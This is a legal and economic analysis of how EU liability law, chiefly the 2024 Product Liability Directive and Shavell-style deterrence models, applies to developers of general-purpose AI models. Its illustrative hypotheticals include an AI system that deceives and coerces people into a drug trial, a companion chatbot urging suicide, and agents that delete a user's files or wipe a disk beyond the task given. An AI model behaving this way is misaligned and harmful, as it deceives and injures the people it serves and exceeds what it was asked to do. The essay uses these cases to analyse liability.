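# EU liability law and the safety of general-purpose AI

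## How liability can make AI developers more careful

Liability law decides who pays when one party's activity harms another. In the European Union, most of it is national law, and each member state's courts decide whether an injured person can recover money, from whom, and on what proof. EU legislation harmonises a few areas, including liability for defective products, and in 2024 the EU rewrote its product liability rules to cover software, including AI. This matters for AI safety because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. The strength of that incentive depends on the details of the law and on how much money the company has to lose.

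Under fault-based liability, the claimant has to show that the defendant broke a duty of care, for instance by releasing a model without tests that any competent developer would have run. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. EU product liability is called strict, but the claimant must still show a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, traces this mixture to a 1985 compromise in which industry accepted the strict label in return for several negligence-like elements, including the development risk defence. This defence frees a manufacturer from liability if the science of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

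An authority can set rules for companies in advance and punish a breach even if it harmed nobody. Liability law instead lets a company choose its own precautions and may require it to pay if they fail.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets rules in advance. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some practices, regulates general-purpose models, and imposes duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting CVs and scoring exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The law firm COBALT reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Authorities enforce the Act, and it gives injured people no general right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive (PLD), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, gives them that right for certain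 harms from defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive (AILD) in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but formally withdrew it in October 2025.

EU law also distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Recital 97 of the AI Act describes models as components that need additions, such as a user interface, to become systems. A chatbot, for example, is a system built on a model. A single general-purpose model may be part of thousands of systems that other companies sell. According to the European Commission, an AI agent typically contains such a model and counts as a system. The boundary can be awkward in practice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, defended itself against privacy regulators by arguing that its algorithm was a neutral model,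 separate from its database of faces.

### The deterrence argument

Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard, say a further month of testing or a monitor that can halt an agent. Without liability, the people whom the safeguard would protect are mostly strangers, and the developer gains little by protecting them. Liability gives it a financial stake in their safety. A developer that looks only at its expected costs will buy the safeguard if

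c < Δp × min(sH, A)

where c is the cost of the safeguard, Δp the cut in the probability of harm, H the size of the harm, s the share of the harm that the law makes the developer pay, and A the assets it can lose. The "min" picks the smaller of the two amounts, because no court can collect more than the company has. The condition adapts a model in Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a founding text in the economics of accident law.

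In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs €3m and cuts the chance of a €500m harm from 2% to 1%. If the developer would have to pay for the whole harm (s = 1), the safeguard reduces its expected liability by €5m, so the developer buys it. If the developer would pay for only 40% of the harm (s = 0.4), the reduction is €2m and it does not buy the safeguard, even though doing so would leave society €2m better off. A developer may pay for less than the whole harm because the law does not compensate some kinds of loss, or because some victims never sue or cannot prove their case.

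Suppose the potential harm is larger, and a €10m safeguard cuts the chance of a €50bn disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. The safeguard reduces society's expected losses by €25m. But a company with €10bn in assets can lose at most €10bn, so its own expected losses fall by only €5m. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the company won't adopt it, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm.

Deterrence therefore needs a law that compensates the harm, claims that succeed, and a defendant that can pay. In the €50bn case, lowering the compensable share s from 1 to 0.4 leaves the expected saving at €5m, because 40% of the harm is €20bn and the company has only €10bn. But if all the claims succeed or fail together on one question of proof, and the chance of success is 40%, the expected saving drops to €2m. Shavell accordingly puts the probability of suit outside the "min". For disasters big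 enough to bankrupt the developer, making proof easier still adds deterrence, but compensating more types of loss may not.

The formula also assumes that developers know Δp and act on it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives reasons to doubt this for leading AI companies: overconfident founders, a race for market share, and safety research that also benefits competitors who did not pay for it. Trout also points out that customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. Liability should therefore make the most difference where the victims are not customers.

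### Liability compared with rules set in advance

Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four factors: whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each approach costs to run. In his formal model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to fit the average. As a result, safe companies spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each company adjusts its care to its own risk, but it spends too little if it might not be sued or lacks the assets to pay for the harm.

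Shavell usually favors combining liability with a regulatory standard. The standard sets a minimum level of care, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it, so the regulator can set a lower minimum than it would need without liability. But if the chance of being sued or the companies' assets are low enough, liability does not lead any company to do more than the standard requires.

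Shavell's model assumes that companies know their own risks, but AI developers are often unsure what their systems will do. Shavell considers a similar case in an extension, where the regulator has information that companies lack. Companies that underestimate the danger take even less care, and regulation can correct the error. That helps only if the regulator does know more. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the best-known advocate of liability for catastrophic AI risk, thinks regulators usually will not. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that regulators can enforce established safety practices, but that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems reliable. That will take research into new safeguards, and he thinks strict liability rewards such research, whereas fault-based liability, which requires only reasonable care, does not.

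### Developers that cannot pay

Economists call a defendant "judgment proof" if it cannot pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the example of a utility with $100m in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Because the utility could not pay for most of those losses, it may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

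Shavell finds the problem less severe under fault-based liability, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability entirely instead of only reducing its chance of having to pay. In the €50bn example, if a court would treat the €10m safeguard as part of due care, buying it removes the developer's whole 0.1% chance of losing €10bn, an expected loss of €10m. The developer breaks even, whereas under strict liability it would lose €5m. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, objects that Shavell treats care as effort, and that strict liability produces more care than fault-based liability when care costs money. Which rule produces more care therefore depends on modelling choices. The finding that strict liability produces too little care is less sensitive to those choices, at least for rare disasters. Money spent on the safeguard is money the developer might have lost in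 bankruptcy anyway, but allowing for that changes the €50bn example by only about €5,000.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, judges whether AI companies are judgment proof by whether they could pay a liability of $20bn, roughly the most that he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether investors put in more money. His figures for these companies date from mid-2025, so his judgments about the start-ups may no longer hold. The worst cases could also cost far more than $20bn. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which no company could pay. It carries a proposal to make the leading AI firms jointly liable for whatever the responsible firm cannot pay, which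 would give each firm a reason to watch the others.

Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces 100 people into a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10m. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $2bn. The court therefore awards each participant a further $20m in punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. This makes the developer pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, while the company still exists and can pay.

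The 0.2% is hard to estimate. At 0.02% the extra award would be a tenth as large, and it is difficult to see how a court could tell which figure was right. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk needs some such estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury at least has an actual failure to study. This seems right, but a regulator can act on a rough judgment that a risk is too high, while a court applying Weil's proposal has to put a number on it. He concedes that US courts resist punitive awards at high multiples of the compensation (here, 200 to one) and normally require malice or recklessness, so he looks to legislatures to allow such awards. The PLD compensates for harm done and has no comparable extra award.

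Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, think liability should only fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and they worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil answers that it discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI's wider benefits directly. He admits a more serious weakness, which is that damages for near misses won't deter developers who expect catastrophe to come without smaller failures first. In the discussion under his *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he adds that companies might learn to suppress the small failures without reducing the large risk. He would tie the damages to how far precautions against the small failures also reduce the large risk, and vice versa.

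### Whether insurance closes the gap

Insurance can cover damages that exceed a developer's own assets, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. The law can make insurance compulsory, as Weil proposes, with cover that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful the company is, but weakens it if they cannot. An AI developer's insurer would therefore need to be able to judge the developer's testing and security. Compulsory insurance is also no substitute for liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy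 Working Group*, warn that without liability, insurance is unlikely to make companies bear their costs.

Insurers are more willing to cover some AI risks than others. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 classes of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusion regimes. It found that some losses were expressly covered, some fell under older policies that do not mention AI, and insurers were actively excluding others. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) expects the gaps to close, as they did for cyber insurance, now a $16.6bn business in the United States. The comparison with cyber insurance is more convincing for everyday losses than for catastrophes, because existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, according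 to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024). For risks that no private insurer will take, Trout proposes a compulsory state scheme with fees that rise with each developer's estimated risk.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that even where insurance is available, it may cost more than the added safety is worth. Many injured people already have health insurance or similar cover. If AI companies become strictly liable, their liability insurers pay for the same injuries, and customers fund the duplicate cover through higher prices. The standard case for strict liability is that AI is too opaque for victims to prove fault or defect, so developers would otherwise escape liability. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might then reduce risk, but replies that the people it protects still lose if their insurance costs rise by more than the safety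 is worth. Whether they do is an empirical question, and he offers no measurement in the case he outlines. His argument is also strongest for ordinary injuries, since catastrophes are, on Trout's account, largely uninsured and so leave little cover to duplicate.

### Evidence from other industries

No study has measured whether liability makes AI developers more careful. The nearest evidence comes from medical devices, and it is mixed.

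In 1990 Vitek, a US maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt, and its patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. This alarmed other suppliers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses US medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995 to compare the change in implant patenting after 1990 with the change for other devices. It excludes jaw and breast implants because they were at the centre of the litigation. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting for other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which had better access to foreign polymers. This supports the explanation that suppliers were withdrawing from the market. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo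 estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1bn a year, but they do not subtract any gains in safety.

Lawsuits against manufacturers had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Defendants were about 40% less likely to apply to market a new device in the affected category while litigation was active, which was about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon afterwards, and there was no decline in other categories or slowdown in patenting. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer, judged by reports of deaths and injuries. This is the closest thing to direct support for the deterrence argument, though it comes from an industry where a regulator already screens products before sale.

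Two older studies summarised by Galasso and Luo suggest that liability does not generally discourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that large US firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s also spent more on research, although this correlation does not show which caused which. Galasso and Luo's 2017 study found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, presumably because doctors there had less use for safer equipment.

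The DuPont episode is probably the most instructive for general-purpose AI. Galasso and Luo suggest that it could recur in AI, where large suppliers of a general-purpose input serve many small firms that may go bankrupt when they face claims. The polymer suppliers earned only a small fraction of their revenue from implants, so they lost little by leaving that market. A model provider facing claims from medical applications, for example, could likewise refuse to serve them, which would limit its liability without making the model any safer.

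## Whether the Product Liability Directive reaches providers of general-purpose models

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or PLD, does not mention AI models. Article 4(1) makes software a product. Recital 13 lists AI systems as examples of software and adds that "AI system providers", as defined in the AI Act, should count as manufacturers. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which guide courts but do not bind them. Neither passage mentions companies that develop a general-purpose model and leave the finished systems to others.

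Hacker and Holweg say in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a legal analysis of modified general-purpose models, that the directive explicitly applies to AI models as well as systems. It probably does apply to models, but not explicitly. Recital 13 treats any "developer or producer of software" as a manufacturer and gives AI system providers only as an example. A model provider could reply that the legislators knew the AI Act's distinction between models and systems but mentioned only systems. It could also argue that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, do nothing until another program runs them, so they are data rather than software and fall under recital 13's exclusion of "information". Neither argument helps the provider much once another company has built the model into an app, because Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that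 forms part of a product or connects with it.

A model provider can therefore face claims in two capacities. If it offers its own chatbot, it is the manufacturer of a finished product under Article 8(1)(a), whether or not the model alone would count as a product. If another company builds the model into an app, the provider may be liable under Article 8(1)(b) as the manufacturer of a defective component. This requires that the model's defect made the app defective, and that the app maker integrated the model or agreed to its integration. The second condition will rarely be in doubt.

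### The objection that a chatbot is a service

The PLD covers software that people use through the cloud, but recital 17 excludes "services as such". A chatbot that runs on its provider's servers could be covered or excluded, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on EU law, has not yet ruled on this. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) offers the most detailed proposal for distinguishing software from services. Law professors wrote it, and most of them also worked on the Institute's earlier proposals for revising the directive.

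The Institute distinguishes products from services by asking who is using the software. Someone who drives their own car uses a product, while someone who takes a taxi receives a service from a company that uses the car. For software, it suggests four criteria: who chose this software over other means, who decides when and how often it runs, who enters the prompts or other data, and who is mainly responsible for checking the output. In one example, a lonely person turns to a companion chatbot, which strongly suggests suicide, and the person is severely injured in an attempt. The Institute treats the chatbot as a product because the person, not the company, was using it. In another, a hospital runs a cancer-detection system on a patient's tissue and misses the cancer. The hospital provides the patient with a service, but the company that developed the system supplied a product and can be liable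 for it.

An ordinary general-purpose chatbot easily meets all four criteria. An AI agent that works unattended for hours fits them less clearly, because the user sets the task but does not choose each later step, and perhaps nobody checks the output until the end. But the provider does not choose those steps either, so an agent seems more like a car with a good autopilot than a taxi.

The Institute calls its view tentative. If the CJEU decided that chatbots were services, claimants could fall back on *Veedfald*, a 2001 case about a defective fluid. One hospital had made the fluid, and another run by the same municipality used it in treating a patient. The CJEU held that product liability could apply even though nobody had sold the fluid. By analogy, a company that runs a service on software it developed could be liable as the software's manufacturer. The Institute warns that the court might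 not accept this analogy where the software and the service are closely interwoven, as they are in a chatbot.

The objection that a model is a service is even weaker when the model is inside someone else's app. Components include "related services", meaning digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions, and an app that sends every question to a model over the internet clearly depends on that model. The app maker is then responsible for the model's defects even if the model counts as a service. It is less clear whether the model provider is also responsible, because Article 8(1)(b) makes the "manufacturer" of a component liable, and Article 4(15) lists component manufacturers and providers of related services separately.

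### The objection that the output is only information

In *Krone* (2021), the CJEU refused to apply product liability to a newspaper that had published harmful advice. Much of a general-purpose model's output is text, so a provider could argue that a harmful answer should be treated the same way.

The European Law Institute replies that a system may either display information or generate it. In its example, someone with a skin disease follows a recipe for a horseradish poultice and leaves it on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. If a social media platform only showed a post containing another user's typing error, the newspaper rule applies. If the platform's AI wrote the recipe from several sources, the AI's own functioning caused the injury, and the platform is liable as its manufacturer. The Institute would also hold the platform liable if the AI only selected among existing posts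 but had wrongly learned to show those with the longest treatment time.

On this test, nearly everything a general-purpose model writes is generated. The borderline cases are chatbots that accurately quote a web page containing an error. The distinction also fits recital 13, which describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution", which a printed column cannot do. But *Krone* concerned the 1985 directive and a newspaper. Until the CJEU hears a case about AI, providers can reasonably argue that advice in words is information, regardless of who or what composed it.

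### How liability moves along the supply chain

The maker of an app is liable for defects in the components it integrates, so an injured person can always sue the app maker for a defective model. The parties will dispute whether the model provider is liable too.

Article 11(1)(f) gives component makers a defence. The model provider is not liable if it proves that the defect in the app came from the app's design, or from instructions that the app maker gave to the provider. In one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a maintenance chatbot looks up answers in a company's out-of-date documents, and a worker is hurt. Hacker and Holweg would hold the company that built the chatbot liable, not the model provider, because the mistake lies in the choice of documents.

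A manufacturer can also normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence where the defect results from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A provider that runs a model on its own servers therefore remains responsible for defects that appear later. A provider that lets customers download the weights has a stronger argument that it has lost control, although it can still publish a corrected version. The directive thus treats hosted models more strictly, even though a host can monitor use and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

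Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. Article 4(18) uses the threshold for "substantial" set by product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

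Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is the relevant safety law, so a company that becomes a model's new provider under the Act should also become its new manufacturer under the PLD. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, proposed in a consultation that a company modifying a model should become its provider only if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use at least 10²⁵ operations, which very few customers would do.

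Hacker and Holweg see the appeal of a clear numerical threshold but object that it measures the wrong thing. Even a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on new data) can make a model misbehave in unexpected ways. Other changes, such as connecting the model to a collection of documents or rewriting its standing instructions, involve no training. Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured check for major new risks. Either test would be enough to make the company a provider.

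The compute threshold may matter less in court than this debate suggests. The AI Act defines substantial modification for high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg extend that definition to models only by analogy. If a court rejected the analogy and found no other safety rule with a threshold, it would apply the PLD's own test, which depends on risk rather than computing power.

A substantial modification does not automatically release the original provider, which must still prove that the defect arose later and outside its control. Control includes modifications that the provider "authorises or consents to", so it probably covers fine-tuning through the provider's own paid service. It is less clear whether a licence that permits anyone to modify downloaded weights amounts to consent. If it did, providers of downloadable models would have much less protection than Hacker and Holweg assume.

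Hacker and Holweg propose a test that runs the same prompts through the original and the modified model. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, they would hold only the modifier liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, they would hold the original's provider liable. The provider and the modifier may both be liable if both contributed to the harm. The test requires a working copy of the original, so they suggest a voluntary repository of reference versions. The provider also has its own reason to keep a copy, since it has to prove its defence.

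When several companies are liable for the same harm, Article 12 lets the injured person claim the full amount from any of them. A company that pays can then seek reimbursement (recourse) from the others under national law. Article 15 prevents companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person, but an app maker can agree to waive recourse against the maker of a software component that is a small enterprise or microenterprise. The directive does not specify whether large model providers can obtain similar waivers through their standard terms. If national law allows this, the final cost could fall on the app maker, and the model provider would have less reason to improve the model.

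### Open weights and providers outside the EU

Article 2(2) of the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". The presumption in Recital 14 is that non-profit organisations qualify and that uploading software to an open repository does not by itself place it on the market. Supply is commercial if the provider charges a price or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

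A company that publishes its weights at no charge will not necessarily benefit from the exclusion for free and open-source software. It has to show that the model is free and open-source, which recital 14 describes as openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute. A licence that forbids certain uses, or a release of weights without the code behind them, may not meet that description. The company must also have acted outside the course of a commercial activity. Article 4(7) recognises that a product can be supplied "free of charge" in the course of such an activity, and a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services appears to be acting commercially. Where the exclusion does apply, whoever builds the software into a commercial product bears the risk under recital 15.

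If the manufacturer is outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) lets a victim also sue two parties inside it, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, so the victim does not have to enforce a judgment abroad. An importer is whoever places a product from a non-EU country on the EU market. A US provider that sells access directly to European users may have no separate importer, which makes the representative more important.

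The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, with an exception for some open-source models. It seems that victims could sue that representative if the provider counts as a manufacturer. Article 4(11) of the PLD covers anyone in the EU with a written mandate to act for a manufacturer "in relation to specified tasks", and recital 37 refers to appointments under EU legislation, with product safety law as an example. The PLD does not require the mandate to mention compensation, which weakens the objection that a representative agreed only to deal with regulators about paperwork. A representative of a component's manufacturer is also liable. A firm offering this service would be wise to demand insurance or an indemnity from the provider, particularly if the firm has few assets.

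### A medication app in three variants

Suppose a start-up sells a medicine-dosing app built on a large US provider's general-purpose model. A parent asks the app how much medicine to give a feverish child. The app recommends ten times the safe dose, and the child suffers liver damage and losses of €400,000.

If the start-up uses the unmodified model through the provider's interface, the start-up is liable as the manufacturer of a defective app. The provider is liable too if the model was defective and made the app defective. The provider will probably blame the app's design, for instance because the start-up did not check doses against a medical database. It may also point to terms of use that prohibit medical advice. Those terms cannot exclude its liability to the child, though they might influence which uses a court considers foreseeable. Blaming the app is harder if the model recommends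 the same overdose in reply to a plainly worded question. If the court holds both companies liable, the family can collect the whole €400,000 from the provider, which will recover none of it if the start-up is bankrupt. This gives the provider another reason to refuse medical customers, as the polymer suppliers did.

Now suppose the start-up buys a licence to download the weights, fine-tunes the model heavily on prescription records that list some doses in milligrams instead of micrograms, and runs the result on its own servers. The start-up is still liable for the app. The provider can try to prove that the defect arose later and outside its control. It should succeed if the original model gives the correct dose when asked the same question, unless the court treats the licence as consent to the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning might have used 1% of the original computing power, far below the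 AI Office's threshold, but that does not help the start-up, because it manufactured the app regardless of how much it changed the model. The threshold would matter more if the start-up had sold the modified model to another company that built the app, because the start-up might then argue that it was not the model's manufacturer.

In the last variant, a university laboratory has published the weights for no commercial purpose, under an open-source licence. The PLD does not apply to the laboratory, so the family can sue only the start-up. If the start-up cannot pay, the family depends on whatever compensation scheme its country has. If a company had published the same weights to promote its cloud business, this exclusion would probably not apply, and the company would have to prove that the error was not in the model it released.

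### Which models fall under the new rules

The new directive covers only products released after 9 December 2026, regardless of when the injury occurs. A model released in November 2026 that injures someone in 2028 therefore falls under the 1985 directive, which left it disputed whether software was a product. Each physical item has its own release date, but a hosted model has no individual items. The obvious date to use is the model's first release in the EU, although someone who subscribed later might argue for a later one.

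An app and its model can also have different release dates. If the medication app was released in January 2027 but used a model released in October 2026, the new rules would cover the app and make its maker responsible for the model's defects. Whether the rules also cover the model provider depends on whether a court uses the release date of the app or of the component, and Article 2(1) refers only to "products".

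An update can bring an older model under the new rules. Under recital 40, a product counts as newly supplied when its manufacturer substantially modifies it through an update or when continuous learning substantially changes it. A security fix would not count as a substantial modification. Giving a text-only chatbot the ability to operate a computer probably would, since it changes what the product does and creates new hazards. However, under the PLD's own test, a change is not substantial if the manufacturer foresaw it in the initial risk assessment, so a provider with a broadly written assessment might keep an old model under the old rules through several upgrades. A substantial modification also restarts the period, normally ten years, after which claims expire.

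Directives take effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by the same date. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software developer's guide to the changes, reports that the German parliament passed its law on 8 October and that it was published on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but software may still not count as a product under that law.

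## Which AI harms the directive compensates, and what a claimant must prove

A claimant must prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. But many of the losses that AI causes are of kinds that the directive does not compensate.

### Who can claim, and for what

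Article 5 gives the right to compensation only to natural persons, so a company cannot claim for its own losses. But it can take over an injured person's claim, as a health insurer might after paying for treatment. An association can sue on behalf of many victims where EU or national law allows it.

Article 6 limits compensation to certain types of damage, including death and personal injury. Personal injury includes "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, which Recital 21 describes as certified damage that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment. The European Law Institute thinks this may be narrower than some national definitions of injury. A teenager who develops clinical depression after months of using a companion chatbot may therefore have a claim, but one whose anxiety falls short of a diagnosis does not.

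The directive compensates damage to property unless the owner used the property exclusively for professional purposes, which the defendant has to prove. It compensates loss of data only if the data had no professional use at all. Suppose a freelance translator installs an AI agent to tidy her laptop, and the agent deletes her family photographs and her invoices and leaves the laptop unable to start. She can claim for the laptop, even though she also works on it, and for the photographs, but not for the invoices. If she has a backup of the photographs, she probably cannot claim for them either.

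A person with one of these types of damage can recover all the material losses that follow from it, such as lost income, and compensation for pain and suffering if national law provides it. The directive does not cover pure economic loss. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), for example, JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and the directive covers harm to people, not lost money. Recital 24 also excludes liability for privacy infringements or discrimination by themselves. If a chatbot revealed one user's medical history to another, or a recruitment model rejected qualified women, the victims would have to rely on data protection or equality law instead of the directive.

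### The safety that the public may expect

Under Article 7, courts judge a product by the safety that the public at large may expect, not by what the individual claimant expected. They consider how the company presents the product, its foreseeable uses, and its intended users. Warnings do not make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that "AI can make mistakes" should do little to protect a provider whose chatbot is more dangerous than the public may expect.

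The claimant does not have to find an error in the code. According to the European Law Institute, it may be enough to show that the software's behaviour creates a risk that people can reasonably expect not to face. But the Institute warns that errors are a constant feature of software, so an injury does not by itself prove a defect.

The defect test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose once in a million medical answers, and doctors do so more often. A court would probably find a defect if it looked only at that answer, but it might find the model safer than the public expects if it looked at the model's whole record. Lawyers disagree about whether courts may weigh a product's benefits against its risks, and the CJEU has not settled the matter.

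Recital 30 allows a court to treat a product as defective because another from the same series was, and gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products with very high safety expectations. All users of a hosted model typically share the same weights, so if courts extended this reasoning to software, one successful claim could make later claims about the same model much easier.

### Getting evidence from the developer

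A model's provider holds most of the evidence about it. Article 9 lets a claimant who has sued and shown that the claim is plausible obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, to the extent necessary and proportionate. This could include test results, conversation logs and internal incident reports. Under recital 42, the defendant may also have to create documents by compiling evidence it already has. Trade secrets don't automatically prevent disclosure, but the court must consider them and can restrict who sees the documents.

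The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. A family that sues only the maker of an app may therefore be unable to get the model provider's test results, which is a good reason to sue both companies.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage. An agent wiping a disk when asked to rename a file would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but a model giving plausible but wrong medical advice probably would not.

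Article 10(4) will often matter more for AI. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or prove that the difficulties exist.

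The presumption can cover both the defect and the causal link. Suppose a court finds a 60% chance that a model was defective, and a 60% chance that the defect, if there was one, caused the injury. If 60% counts as "likely", the court could presume both, although the chance that a defect caused the injury is only 36%. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but the presumption stands if the evidence about the defendant's model is inconclusive. Claimants will benefit most in countries where courts normally demand a high degree of probability, and less where courts already decide on the balance of probabilities.

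### Whether a breach of the AI Act shows a defect

Article 10(2)(b) presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory product safety requirements meant to protect against the type of harm that occurred. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls defectiveness "the hinge between liability and regulatory compliance". In *AI, Data and Transformative Technologies*, the law firm Osborne Clarke expects the AI Act to be a main source of safety requirements for AI in physical machines.

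The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fit Article 10(2)(b) less well. All providers must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy, but a breach of those duties is weak evidence that a model is likely to injure anyone. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

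A provider could object that these are duties on companies, whereas Article 10(2)(b) refers to a *product* that does not comply. The objection is convincing for a late incident report, because the delay does not make the model more dangerous. It is much weaker if the provider released a model without reducing a known risk that it would help criminals attack hospitals, because the missing safeguard is then a property of the model. The claimant's injury must also be of the type the duty is meant to prevent. Systemic risks are large-scale risks, so a patient hurt in a major cyberattack has a better argument than a child who receives one wrong dose.

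The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, so breaking it does not trigger the presumption, though the Code may still help claimants. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, and describe this in a written safety framework. A claimant could ask for that framework under Article 9. If the company publicly promised a safeguard but left it out, the promise would also be relevant to what the public was entitled to expect.

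The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties temporarily removes one source of presumptions. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), confirms that the duties now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites delays in technical standards and national supervision as the reasons. For almost a year after the PLD takes effect, a claimant injured by a stand-alone high-risk system cannot cite a breach of these duties. For AI in products, this period lasts nearly 20 months. Claimants can still rely on other safety laws or on what the public may expect.

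One permanent change in the regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether some systems count as high-risk. Recital 7 excludes AI meant only for user assistance or convenience. Even after 2028, fewer systems will therefore be subject to high-risk duties that could be breached.

The delay affects app makers more than model providers. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (EdLaw, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*), and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (law firm HSF Kramer, *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers*, 2026).

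### When another person's act comes between the model and the harm

A chatbot usually causes injury when someone follows its advice. EU law does not define the causal link a claimant must prove. National courts apply their own tests, such as whether the harm was foreseeable or sufficiently direct, provided these do not make the directive ineffective. The European Law Institute acknowledges that similar cases could therefore end differently in different countries. It cites a non-binding principle from a 2020 study by Wendehorst and Duller, under which people's foreseeable reactions to software are part of how the software operates. On that view, a doctor's misplaced trust in a diagnostic model would not break the causal link.

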